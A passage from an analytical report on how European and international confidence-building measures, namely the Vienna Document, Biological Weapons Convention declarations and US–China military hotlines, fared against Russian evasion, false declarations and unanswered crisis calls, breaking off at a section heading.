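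Russia also used the old Stockholm exemption from 42 days' notice for unannounced alerts, now usually called snap exercises. President Putin ordered higher military readiness in 2013, and by November 2017 the army had held 24 large snap exercises, according to Russia's chief of the general staff. Some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops. The Stockholm drafters had not planned for a country that held several very large alerts a year.

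### Russia's defence

Russian officials replied that a snap exercise tests whether units can respond to a surprise, and that advance notice would ruin the test. Snap exercises do serve that purpose, and other armies hold them too. But this doesn't explain why so many had to be so large, or why Russia could not notify foreign governments confidentially without telling the troops.

Russia pointed out that some Western estimates of the size of Zapad-2017 were too high and said this proved that fears about the exercise had been wildly exaggerated. The article published by NATO argues that nobody should have had to estimate the size. This is persuasive on the question of openness, though NATO was a party to the dispute and the most alarming estimates did help Russia make its case.

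Russia had its own complaints about NATO's capabilities and its exercises near Russian borders, and some reason to feel rebuffed over the rules. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia proposed several times before 2014 to modernise the Vienna Document, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended the treaty on conventional forces in 2007. Later in the decade NATO members became willing to negotiate, but by then Russia had withdrawn its proposals and demanded that the alliance first give up its "containment" policy. The well-known gaps in the rules remained because the two sides never wanted to close them at the same time. OSCE states did agree four smaller changes, one of which encourages them to voluntarily announce significant exercises below the thresholds.

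### Georgia and Crimea

Before 2022, Russia had twice gone to war during or soon after an exercise. The Kavkaz-2008 exercise near the Georgian border ended on 2 August 2008, but the troops stayed, and five days later Russian forces began operations inside Georgia. In 2014, Russia used a snap exercise to mask troop movements at the start of the crisis over Crimea.

States used the Vienna Document often in 2014. Ukraine invoked Chapter III to invite unarmed military and civilian personnel from other OSCE states, who began work in Odesa. By that October, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits in Ukraine, and 11 states in five visits in Russia. Foreign officers could inspect places where Ukraine had nothing to hide, but they could not inspect the areas that mattered most. The OSCE's visitors could not get into Crimea, and the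 measures did not operate in other areas outside the Ukrainian government's control.

Engvall drew lessons from both conflicts in a 2020 article, *Military confidence-building in crises*, which Davis quotes. Engvall argues that a party that has decided on war tends to comply less, limit what others can see and use disinformation to hide its intentions, so the measures work worst when neighbours most need them. In Georgia, Russia understated the size of an exercise and left the troops in place when it ended. In 2014, it stopped outsiders from observing Crimea.

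This pattern would have been difficult to use as an alarm, however. Russia also divided exercises and understated their size in 2009 and 2017, and no new invasion followed. Lehti judges that even Zapad-2013, held months before the annexation of Crimea, was probably a test of military reforms and not a preparation for the annexation. A government that mobilised each time Russia announced 12,000 troops and sent several times as many would have mobilised repeatedly. By 2021, evasion on this scale was normal Russian behaviour, so it was weak evidence of a coming attack. A refused inspection or an unanswered request was more unusual and therefore more informative.

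### From April 2021 to 24 February 2022

Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document in April 2021, as Russian forces gathered near its border and in Crimea, and asked for a joint meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation. Russia reportedly did not attend. It also declined to explain its movements, maintaining that it had no obligation to do so. In late April it ordered a partial withdrawal, and in May it let Swiss inspectors into the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, near Ukraine. Only OSCE governments may read their report, so outsiders do not know what the inspectors saw or whether the visit reassured anyone.

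Thousands of Russian troops returned to the area in November, and in December several states tried again to use the Chapter III procedure. On 29 December Putin and President Lukashenko of Belarus agreed to hold a joint exercise in Belarus in February or March.

Latvia was due to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions in western Russia in January 2022. Russia refused, citing Covid-19, and stopped hosting inspections and evaluation visits altogether that month. The Latvian defence ministry noted that the pandemic had not kept Russia from moving large numbers of troops at the same time.

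Still, a refusal was weaker evidence of bad intentions than usual, because many states had stopped hosting physical inspections since 2020 and had also cited the pandemic. Russia's refusal stood out because of its timing and because Russia had received the Swiss eight months earlier, during the same pandemic.

On 8 February the French president, Emmanuel Macron, met Putin in Moscow and said afterwards that Putin had assured him Russia would not make the crisis worse. On 9 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used Chapter III to ask Belarus to explain in detail the joint exercise Allied Resolve, due to begin the next day. Belarus answered that the exercise was too small for the reporting rules to apply. Estonian officials called the answer "insufficient".

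Ukraine sent its own Chapter III request to Russia on 11 February, asking about military activity near its territory and in occupied Crimea. Russia did not reply within the 48 hours allowed, and on 13 February Ukraine asked for an emergency meeting. Russia called the request groundless and did not attend the consultation on 15 February or the joint session of the two OSCE bodies on 18 February.

The American delegation told that session that Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, compared with about 100,000 on 30 January. According to the statement, which Lehti quotes, the estimate included Russia's National Guard, other internal security units and the Russian-led forces already in eastern Ukraine, as well as the troops along the border, in Crimea and in Belarus. It was therefore broader than a count of soldiers on exercise, but even a tenth of these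 people would have been enough to require both notice and observers under the Vienna Document.

Belarus was more forthcoming than Russia that week, but this did little to protect Ukraine. On 14 February the Belarusian and Ukrainian defence ministers agreed to send observers to each other's exercises. Ten days later Russian forces attacked Ukraine from the north, through Belarus, as well as from the east and south. Belarus apparently sent no troops, so Ukraine's agreement was with a government that did not command the attacking army. After 2000, Ukraine, Belarus and Poland had also signed bilateral agreements on the openness of exercises. Anthony (2022), in *Can Confidence and Security Building Measures (CSBMs) help manage European crises?*, remarks that such local measures offer exposed states limited protection from problems that they did not create.

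### Did the regime fail?

More than four years before the invasion, Sutyagin wrote for RUSI that the Vienna Document let its signatories "behave with impunity" and had "outlived its purpose". He also pointed out that Russia hid the size of its own exercises while still receiving full information about those of other European states. If he is right, the measure was worse than useless to its honest signatories, because it gave a hostile state intelligence about their exercises.

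Davis agrees that Europe's arms control system could not prevent war, citing Georgia, Crimea, eastern Ukraine, the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh and the 2022 invasion. But he thinks such a system can at best provide early warning, and that the Vienna Document did this in 2022 by letting states draw critical attention to the build-up. In *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*, Rosa-Hernández (2023) similarly argues that the document was not designed to stop an invasion, but that it made it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to challenge Russia publicly and put their suspicions on record.

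The second verdict better matches the purpose of the rules. The Stockholm negotiators had counted on a refused inspection to serve as a warning, and Russia refused one in early 2022. The Chapter III procedure was also fast enough, since Ukraine completed all its stages in a week and finished six days before the attack.

The document's contribution is easy to overstate, though, because governments could also have learned of the build-up from the news. The figure of 190,000 troops was an American estimate, not a count by Vienna Document inspectors. Reuters was publishing satellite pictures of the deployment in Belarus by 6 February, and Washington was deliberately releasing intelligence about Russia's plans. Measuring the document's own effect requires asking what governments would have known and done without it.

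That contribution probably did little to help find the troops and more to remove innocent explanations. Satellite pictures can show tanks in a field, but not whether they are there for an exercise. Russia had several chances to supply dates, units and numbers that others could have checked, and took none of them. This didn't prove that an attack was coming, since Russia had also stayed away from the meeting in April 2021 and had not attacked. By mid-February, however, it had refused an inspection, ignored a formal request and missed two meetings, while its forces had nearly doubled in less than three weeks.

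Lehti puts much of the blame on how other governments responded to the warning. They held consultations but did not impose economic sanctions before the attack, although this was the most concrete step available to them. He writes that waiting for the invasion seems to have been easier. It is far from certain that earlier sanctions would have deterred Putin, and sanctions imposed for missing a meeting would have been hard to justify. But Lehti is right that the Vienna Document could only produce evidence and that governments had to decide whether to act on it.

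The known loopholes mattered less in 2022 than one might expect from the arguments over Zapad. Belarus did rely on the threshold in its reply to the Baltic states, but Russia stopped carrying out the measures, admitting no inspectors and answering no questions. The Zapad exercises show poor design and misuse of the gaps it left, whereas the decisive failure in early 2022 was non-implementation. Better drafting would have closed the gaps. A lower threshold would have forced Russia to break the rules openly, and perhaps sooner, but it was plainly willing to break them.

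There is little evidence of false assurance. Russia's neighbours had distrusted its declarations for years, and the Baltic states rejected the Belarusian reply at once. Putin's promise to Macron was a more obvious attempt to reassure, but he made it in private talks unrelated to the Vienna Document.

### The document since the invasion

Russia did not withdraw from the Vienna Document after the invasion. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said in August 2022 that the document remained formally in force but had no prospect of being put into practice. He added that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence. Sutyagin had made much the same complaint about Russia.

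In March 2023 Russia confirmed that it was no longer sharing the annual data on its armed forces. *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) sets out the reasons that Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, had given. He objected that any data Russia supplied would reach the Czech Republic, which had suspended its commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine, which had said that it would not take part in the 2023 exchange. He also accused 29 states of sending some notifications late, and Bulgaria, France and Poland of failing to invite Russians to visit military bases. He complained too that Russia had learned from the press about Orion-23, a large multinational exercise in France. The United States replied that it was still meeting all its commitments, including those towards Russia.

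Some of these grievances may have been genuine. A state at war has reason to hide the location of its forces from its enemy, and Ukraine was in the same position. But Russia had stopped receiving inspectors before it invaded, so the Western response to the war can't explain its initial non-compliance.

Most other members kept supplying their data. By February 2023, 50 states had done so for the year, although Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine were late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had filed nothing for years. Russia was the only major military power that had not supplied data, which is a serious gap in a system whose main purpose is now to monitor Russia.

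Russia had stopped applying the Vienna Document by the time of Zapad-2025, which ran from 12 to 16 September, but a Belarusian general said before the exercise that his country had notified all the participating states and invited observers. Belarus also said that it had cut the planned 13,000 troops by almost half and moved parts of the exercise away from NATO's borders. According to the European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025), by Alexander Graef, Lithuanian intelligence expected no more than 30,000 troops in all, 8,000 of them in Belarus. On troop numbers alone, Belarus did not have to give notice of an exercise with 8,000 troops. But if the Lithuanian estimate was right, its notice covered little more than a quarter of the troops involved, and the other 22,000 or so would have been in Russia.

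Western governments have reason to be wary of this openness. Belarus let Russia attack Ukraine from its territory and depends increasingly on Moscow. It also continues to request inspections in NATO countries, and Rosa-Hernández warns that it could pass information on to Russia, which would receive Western data without supplying any of its own. Graef, however, sees a consistent and independent Belarusian interest in such measures. The country has stayed in the Open Skies Treaty and has proposed mutual inspections up to 80 kilometres on either side of its borders. A NATO government loses very little by accepting an invitation to watch an exercise, so long as nobody assumes that observers have seen the whole exercise.

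The 2011 edition of the Vienna Document is still current. The OSCE presents its confidence-building measures as agreed commitments, not gestures of goodwill, which accurately describes what governments have signed. In practice, however, the Vienna Document is not operational while the war lasts (Zagorski, 2024). Graef (2025) expects the future of Europe's measures to depend on how the war ends. He suggests that the OSCE could help monitor a ceasefire and reconsider the rules on notifying and observing exercises.

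To repair the notification system, Anthony suggests lowering the thresholds in the bilateral agreements between Belarus and its neighbours and covering more types of security forces. Lower thresholds would make it harder to hide another exercise like Zapad-2017, but they would not have got the Latvian inspectors into Bryansk. Graef, in an article for the European Leadership Network, comes closer to addressing that problem. He wants governments to treat non-compliance as a sign of political intent and attach clear consequences to it. They would probably have to agree on those consequences before the next crisis, since Ukraine's last round of requests and meetings left them only six days. Looking further ahead, Miotto proposes using the Vienna Document as a model for military AI in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*.

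## Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Unlike the Vienna Document, which lets inspectors compare a declaration with the troops they find, the BWC has never had inspectors. Its members have instead exchanged yearly declarations since 1987 about their laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and, later, their past weapons programmes. The Soviet Union took part in these exchanges while running a large secret weapons programme.

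### Why the treaty relies on declarations

The convention's drafters deliberately left out verification. Living agents reproduce, so inspectors can't account for them by weight as they can for plutonium, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019) quotes a British minister who told negotiators in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was impossible. Britain proposed substitutes, including having the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the United States and the Soviet Union weakened them. Under the treaty that entered into force in 1975, complaints go to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

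In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, while the American and British governments suspected a leak from a weapons plant. The superpowers discussed it privately and resolved little. By the convention's review conference in 1986, many members wanted binding verification, but others preferred to finish the treaty on chemical weapons first and use it as a model. The conference agreed on declarations as a stopgap, "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

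Members enlarged the system in 1991 because it was not working well. The Third BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992) records that participation had disappointed most of them and that some had grave doubts about whether others were obeying the treaty. They added three declarations, expanded the one on laboratories and asked a group of experts to study verification. According to UNIDIR, the group assessed 21 possible measures and found that none could verify compliance alone, although some combinations could. Negotiations on a verification protocol followed but collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The declarations, introduced in 1986 as a stopgap, are still the only formal, regular exchange of information about compliance.

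### What states must declare

Returns are due by 15 April each year and cover the previous calendar year. These are the forms as the 1991 conference left them:

| Form | Subject | Agreed in |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of biological containment | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes, including aims, funding, sites, floor area and staff | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease, especially unusual ones | 1986 |
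| C | Policy on publishing biological research | 1986 |
| D | Scientific conferences and exchanges (dropped in 2011) | 1986 |
| E | National laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1 January 1946 | 1991 |
| G | Factories producing licensed human vaccines | 1991 |

A cover sheet, also added in 1991, allows a government to tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each subject.

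Most of this concerns lawful work, but Form F also covers past offensive programmes. A state must say whether it had one in the period covered, give the dates, and summarise any production, testing, weaponisation, stockpiling and destruction. The 1991 version requests locations "if possible" for past defensive work but does not request them for past offensive work. A government could therefore admit to a weapons programme and complete the form without naming any weapons plant.

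Form B has a similar weakness, because the government concerned fills in the box for an outbreak's suspected source. The form covers events like the one at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and outbreaks near high-security laboratories are among those it treats as particularly important. But if the form had existed then, Soviet officials could have entered "infected meat" as the source.

### The Soviet and Russian returns

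The Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for twelve years when states first exchanged declarations in 1987. Its declarations up to 1991 did not acknowledge the weapons programme. The forms did not yet cover biodefence or past offensive work, so it could leave out most of the programme without giving a false answer to a direct question. But it did have to list any maximum-containment laboratories and describe their work, so any weapons laboratory of that kind must have been either left off the list or described as peaceful.

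The returns did not expose the programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it. The American and British governments then pressed Moscow, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia privately admitted to them that the Soviet Union had had an offensive programme. He confirmed this in an announcement on 11 April 1992. In its return that year, the first to include Form F, Russia explicitly acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty.

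In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visits to check whether Russia was complying with the convention. The Americans and British could visit any non-military biological site in Russia at short notice, while visits to military sites would be reciprocal and would follow principles still to be negotiated. The arrangement broke down after three rounds of visits. UNIDIR credits it with useful lessons for future inspections, but the visits never established whether Russia was complying.

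The US State Department (2025), in its yearly report on arms control compliance, calls the Russian returns since Yeltsin's announcement "incomplete and misleading". It says Russia has acknowledged only part of the Soviet programme, has supplied no evidence of dismantling it, and has made disclosing information about it a crime. Russia's returns have always reported "nothing new to declare" about biodefence research and have never revealed the defence ministry's sites. Yet Russia has spent millions of dollars renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. The State Department concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and still has an offensive one. It first said so explicitly in April 2021, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs.

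The accusation that Russia has biological weapons today is hard for outsiders to judge. The State Department publishes little of its evidence, and a renovated laboratory could serve defence as well as attack. In 2019 UNIDIR found no independently verified public reporting that any state still had an offensive programme.

The complaint about the returns is narrower and better founded, since other governments can compare the returns with what they know about Russian laboratories. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) notes that governments interpret the "nothing new" box in different ways. Those differences could explain a carelessly ticked box, but not why Russia has left military sites out of its returns for thirty years.

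Russia denies having a biological weapons programme and has responded mostly with accusations of its own. In 2022 it complained to the Security Council about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* reports that in May 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Feshchuk's *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*, an article for the Russian state news site Vesti, quotes a Russian general who said in June that newly published American intelligence documents proved Ukrainian violations. Even if some of these charges were true, they would not explain what is missing from Russia's own returns.

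Russia also wants states to declare their military laboratories abroad. This would close a gap, because a country can currently learn about foreign military research in a neighbouring state only if the host or the foreign government chooses to reveal it. The burden would fall mainly on the United States, which is probably one reason Russia wants the change.

### South Africa's missing programme

A government may submit a false or incomplete return even when it has nothing to hide. From 1981 to 1995 South Africa ran a secret chemical and biological warfare programme called Project Coast, aimed largely at opponents of apartheid. After the transition to majority rule, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission held public hearings on the programme, prosecutors put its former head on trial, and UNIDIR helped publish a 300-page history of it. But Rappert and Gould (2014), in *Biological Weapons Convention*,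 found that South Africa had still not declared any offensive biological programme on Form F.

They also searched the records of BWC meetings from 2007 to 2012, found that other governments had said little or nothing about the omission, and interviewed officials and specialists to find out why. One interviewee estimated that 5% of the delegates knew about Project Coast. Some officials doubted that it counted as offensive, because its targets were mostly South Africans and it was meant to produce weapons for assassination rather than for use against another state. Others feared that raising the matter would look like a political attack or embarrass a country that had been constructive in the negotiations.

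The omission seems to have done little harm to South Africa's reputation, and Rappert and Gould conclude that something other than the return gave governments confidence in the country. The likely sources are the public hearings and the change of government. Although this is reassuring about South Africa, it is a poor sign for Form F, because states had evidently stopped relying on it.

Rappert and Gould did not want to shame South Africa into correcting its declaration, because they thought public pressure might produce an amended form but also make other governments more cautious about what they declared. The worry is reasonable, but avoiding public pressure makes accuracy very difficult to enforce. If nobody can correct a friendly government about a documented past programme, it seems unlikely that anyone will confront a hostile government about a secret one.

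### More returns, but not necessarily better ones

Participation has risen slowly. In 2021, 92 members filed declarations, and the share reached 50% for the first time. The number rose to 104 in 2023. In 2024, the latest year the State Department covers, more than 110 filed, or about three in five of the treaty's 186 members. Between 2017 and 2021, 101 states filed at least once, but only 65 filed every year.

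Some of the growth comes from better administration. Until 2006 the UN's disarmament office had no explicit authority to remind governments of the deadline. The Implementation Support Unit, a small UN office in Geneva, took over the task. It sends reminders, runs an electronic filing system and trains officials.

The remaining governments fail to file for various reasons. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024), a Johns Hopkins study based on interviews with 53 diplomats and independent experts, found that many governments struggle to work out which ministries and laboratories hold the information. The first return takes by far the most work, and later ones often start from a copy of the previous year's. Governments also disagree about whether they have to file. The 1986 conference agreed by consensus that members "are to implement" the measures, which some read as binding and others as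 voluntary. Low participation also discourages governments from filing, since officials see little point in contributing to an incomplete collection that few people seem to use.

The number of returns measures whether governments complete the forms, and says nothing about whether their answers are true. The four countries that the State Department singles out in its latest report have very different filing records:

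| State | Filing record | The State Department's complaint about the content |
|---|---|---|
| China | Every year since 1989 | No mention of a past offensive programme, its two production sites or current research on marine toxins |
| Russia | Every year from 2017 to 2021, the period the Implementation Support Unit tabulates | Military sites missing; Soviet programme only partly acknowledged |
| Iran | Twice since 2011, in 2016 and 2021 | Both returns incomplete |
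| North Korea | Once, in 1990 | Declared that it had nothing relevant to report |

Judged by whether they file, China and Russia count as model participants. Russia filed five returns between 2017 and 2021 and Iceland filed none, but it would be odd to find Iceland's record more alarming. Even if every missing state filed next year, the 100% participation rate would not show whether Russia's returns were accurate.

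A missing return is also weak evidence of guilt, because so many harmless governments don't file. The Russian International Affairs Council reports that Germany submitted nothing in 2026, for the first time in 40 years, and says this reinforces Russian suspicions. A break in such a long record is more informative than a missing return from a state that has never filed, but a missed deadline or a dispute between ministries could still explain it. In 2016 Germany invited 20 foreign experts into its military microbiology institute in Munich to judge its compliance.

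### Who reads the returns

No international body checks the returns. The Implementation Support Unit receives them, posts them on its website and counts them, but members have not authorised it to analyse the contents. Before 2006 the UN office simply combined the returns into a document, often more than 1,000 pages long, in a mixture of six languages, and sent out printed copies. There is still no budget for translation, although the filing system has had automatic translation since 2023.

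Analysing the returns falls to national governments. The United States clearly does this and a few others probably do, but the Johns Hopkins interviews left it unclear how much most governments use the returns. Rappert and Gould's interviewees mentioned a lack of national capacity to analyse them. Academics and campaign groups could help, but each government decides whether outsiders may see its return, and in 2023 only 31 of the 104 returns were public.

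The returns also help the countries that compile them. Several delegations told the Johns Hopkins researchers that compiling one had shown them which of their own agencies handled dangerous germs and where their laws had gaps. Poorer countries saw a chance to find research partners. A health ministry that discovers an unregulated laboratory while filling in the form benefits even if no foreign government reads it. This is a good reason to keep the system and help more countries take part, but it doesn't reassure other governments about Russia.

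### Can a false declaration still help?

Defenders of the system can argue that even a false return is useful, because it commits a government to specific claims that a defector, a satellite picture or a scientific paper may later contradict. The State Department uses the returns this way when it compares China's with what it believes about the old production sites. Russia's 1992 return is an even better example, because in it the government formally admitted that the Soviet Union broke the treaty, and later Russian governments can't easily take that back.

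This argument is right about detailed returns, because a list of buildings, staff numbers and publications gives an analyst a lot to check. "Nothing new to declare" is as easy to submit when it is false as when it is true, and it gives an analyst very little to check, so a state that wants to deceive will prefer it.

States also need outside evidence before they can use the declarations to expose a violator, and by then that evidence has usually revealed most of the violation. Once Pasechnik had described the Soviet programme, the British did not need the Soviet declarations to know that it existed. At most, the declarations could show that Moscow had concealed it from its treaty partners as well as from the public.

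A clear contradiction has no effect unless somebody raises it. South Africa is close to an ideal test, because the evidence was public, the programme was over and the new government had no reason to protect its predecessor. South Africa's return still went uncorrected for about two decades, and fear of a powerful adversary can't explain the delay.

The treaty has procedures for challenging a member's compliance. In 1991 governments promised a specific and timely response to any concern, and any member can request a formal consultative meeting. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of deliberately spreading an insect that had destroyed potato crops. Both countries were satisfied with how the meeting was run, although it reached no verdict. The United States published its finding against Russia in 2021 without formally raising it under the treaty. It may have expected nothing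 from a forum that works by consensus. But if the country with the most evidence doesn't use the procedure, governments are unlikely to be embarrassed by their returns.

There is little evidence that the false returns reassured other governments. The United States had publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations by 1984, three years before the first exchange of returns, and still distrusts Russia. States without large intelligence services may have been easier to mislead, but there is no evidence that they relaxed their defences because of a return.

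The Soviet and Russian returns are therefore better described as misuse that mostly failed to deceive than as successful deception. The missing returns are a case of non-implementation, and the lack of anyone to check the answers is a case of poor design.

### Proposals in the working group

Members have been trying to strengthen the treaty in a working group that their 2022 review conference set up. Governments had already submitted ten papers on the declarations between 2018 and 2020. One suggestion was to make clear that the biodefence form covers civilian as well as military programmes. Others would extend the declarations to factories that make animal vaccines, or human vaccines licensed only abroad. These changes would close gaps in the forms, but none would assign anyone to check the answers.

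The working group took up a draft section on confidence-building and transparency in August 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). The section was still in dispute when the group met in August 2026. CBW Events' daily account of that meeting, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), reports that Russia pressed the group to consider existing proposals, including its own on military laboratories abroad. The Peruvian diplomat in charge of the section tried to balance changes to the forms against voluntary measures. Iran and the United States both asked for more time. The delegations approved the whole section on 21 August.

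Their approval is provisional because the group works by consensus, and no government is committed to any part of the report unless all of them accept the whole. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the report would then go to a review conference in 2027. The draft also provides for a new working group to discuss verification, but in August delegations still disagreed about whether any arrangements that group discussed could be legally binding.

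## Chinese military hotlines that went unanswered

A government knows within hours that its hotline call has gone unanswered, whereas a false weapons declaration may go undetected for years. American calls to China have gone unanswered in most of the two countries' military crises since 1999. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the White House under President Biden, complained in 2021 that the hotlines had "just rung, kind of endlessly in empty rooms". His description suggests neglect, but in several cases Chinese officials plainly received the request, and their leaders either had not decided what to say or did not want to talk.

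### What the channels were for

The United States and China negotiated many of their channels after periods of tension. Talks on the presidential link, for example, followed the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan.

| Year | Channel | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Regular talks on the safety of ships and aircraft |
| 1998 | Presidential telephone link | Quick, direct conversation between the two leaders |
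| 2008 | Defence telephone link | Secure calls between senior defence officials, with video from 2015 |
| 2014 | Memorandum on notification | Telling each other about major military activities |
| 2014 | Memorandum on rules of behaviour | Safe conduct when ships meet, extended to aircraft in 2015 |

To use the defence telephone link, one government must first request an encrypted call with the other. Under the terms in Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), it must do so at least 48 hours ahead, and the other side has 24 hours to respond. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* gives the response time as 48 hours or more, and adds that officials can talk immediately if both sides want to. Under either account, a government can follow the agreement and still leave its rival waiting through the first day of a crisis.

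An American request to speak with a Chinese official goes first to an office of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and that office has to approve the call. Crisis Group therefore considers the link more useful for preventing a crisis than for managing one. High-level calls on the link rose from two in 2017 to seven in 2020.

The 2014 rules of behaviour also have gaps. They are not binding, and they ask crews to keep a "safe distance" that depends on the circumstances. American and Chinese experts agree that the rules do not cover encounters in either country's territorial sea. But the two governments disagree about where China has a territorial sea, so they also disagree about whether the rules apply to some of the most likely confrontations. In September 2018 a Chinese warship came within 41 metres of an American destroyer near Gaven Reef, one of the disputed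 areas. This is poor design, but more precise wording would have required the two governments to settle a sovereignty dispute first.

The maritime talks have often stalled over their agenda. China wants to discuss why American forces operate so close to its coast, while the United States wants to discuss only how they can operate there safely. When the two sides did not hold a planned meeting in December 2020, the American command in the Pacific publicly called the Chinese military a "no-show". A Chinese analyst told Crisis Group that the Americans had refused every Chinese request beforehand.

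### Who called and who answered

| Episode | Who tried to reach China | Channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Clinton | Presidential link | President Jiang took a call about a week later |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | The US embassy in Beijing | Diplomatic telephone lines | Almost no answer for 12 hours |
| Harassment of the *Impeccable*, 2009 | US defence officials | Military hotline | A conversation about 24 hours later |
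| Seizure of an underwater drone, 2016 | The US Navy at the scene | Radio | The Chinese ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| Fear of an American attack, 2020 | General Milley and a Pentagon official | Defence telephone link | Chinese officials took the calls |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Defense Secretary Austin and General Milley | Not reported | Neither reached his counterpart |
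| Balloon, 2023 | Austin | Defence telephone link | China's defence minister refused the call |

American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. Jiang Zemin broke off military contacts, and when he finally took Clinton's call, Clinton apologised and said the bombing had been an accident. The hotline itself had worked a year earlier, when Clinton used it to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

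On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The few officials who answered the American embassy's calls that day supplied no information.

Crisis Group reports that neither side used the presidential link, but in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023), Michael Green, then an Asia adviser at the White House, recalls that President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang and failed. Both accounts could be right if Bush's staff tried another route. The Americans eventually sent a letter saying they were "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for entering Chinese airspace without clearance, but did not apologise for the collision. China released the crew, and returned the plane three months after the collision.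 Silence was only part of the trouble, because each government had also taken a public position before it knew all the facts.

In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, a US surveillance ship, and demanded that it leave the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," says Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy. But Haenle (2021), who was on the National Security Council staff, counts the incident as a success in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, writing that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped to resolve it. A conversation a day later can still settle a dispute, though it is too late to prevent a collision. That delay was also shorter than the 48 hours' notice in Crisis Group's account of the agreement.

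The drone case is a weak example of an unanswered hotline because the Americans don't seem to have tried the defence link. China returned the drone within a week.

The calls of autumn 2020 are the clearest success. From July, rumours spread in Beijing that President Trump would attack Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands to help his re-election. Chad Sbragia, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said that by mid-October Chinese anxieties "had gone off the rails". He and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told their Chinese counterparts over the defence link that no attack was coming. On 29 October a Chinese defence spokesperson publicly repeated that the United States had no intention of creating a military crisis. Chinese officials told the Americans that the information had been extremely important.

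China suspended a range of dialogues with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that November to resume them. Three months later, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, which Washington said was spying and Beijing said was studying the weather. Within hours, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin requested a call with his Chinese counterpart, General Wei Fenghe, who declined. Five days later, China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Freeman and McFarland (2026) note in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Washington had understood the hotline to be for exactly this kind of incident.

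None of these unanswered calls led to fighting. The Americans called in 1999 and 2023 after the bombs had fallen and the balloon was down, so the refusals damaged relations more than they raised the immediate danger of a clash. China has not yet faced a call about a battle in progress. Chinese experts told Crisis Group that Beijing would pick up in a "real crisis", but nothing in the record shows whether they are right.

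### The hotline between Tokyo and Beijing

Japan has had similar trouble with a much newer hotline, which the Japanese and Chinese defence ministries opened in March 2023. According to Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls*, they have used it once, for a courtesy call of about 20 minutes between the two ministers.

In July 2024 a Japanese destroyer, the *Suzutsuki*, entered Chinese territorial waters by accident. A month later a Chinese military aircraft entered Japanese airspace for the first time. In the summer of 2025 Chinese fighters flew unusually close to Japanese patrol and intelligence aircraft, once coming within about 45 metres. Japanese officials say they tried to arrange senior-level talks through the hotline in these cases but that China did not agree.

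Beijing reportedly insisted that the Japan-China hotline agreement allow up to 48 hours before a conversation has to begin. A former member of the Japanese government who helped create the line says the two sides differed from the start about its purpose and urgency. Japan wanted immediate contact, while China seems to have wanted diplomats to arrange each conversation first. Japanese officials point out that most incidents end within minutes.

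All of this comes from Japanese officials, several of them anonymous, and Chinese officials may describe the requests differently. The *Suzutsuki* case is still interesting because Japan was the intruder and had an innocent explanation to offer, so China had little to lose by listening.

### Why Chinese leaders might not answer

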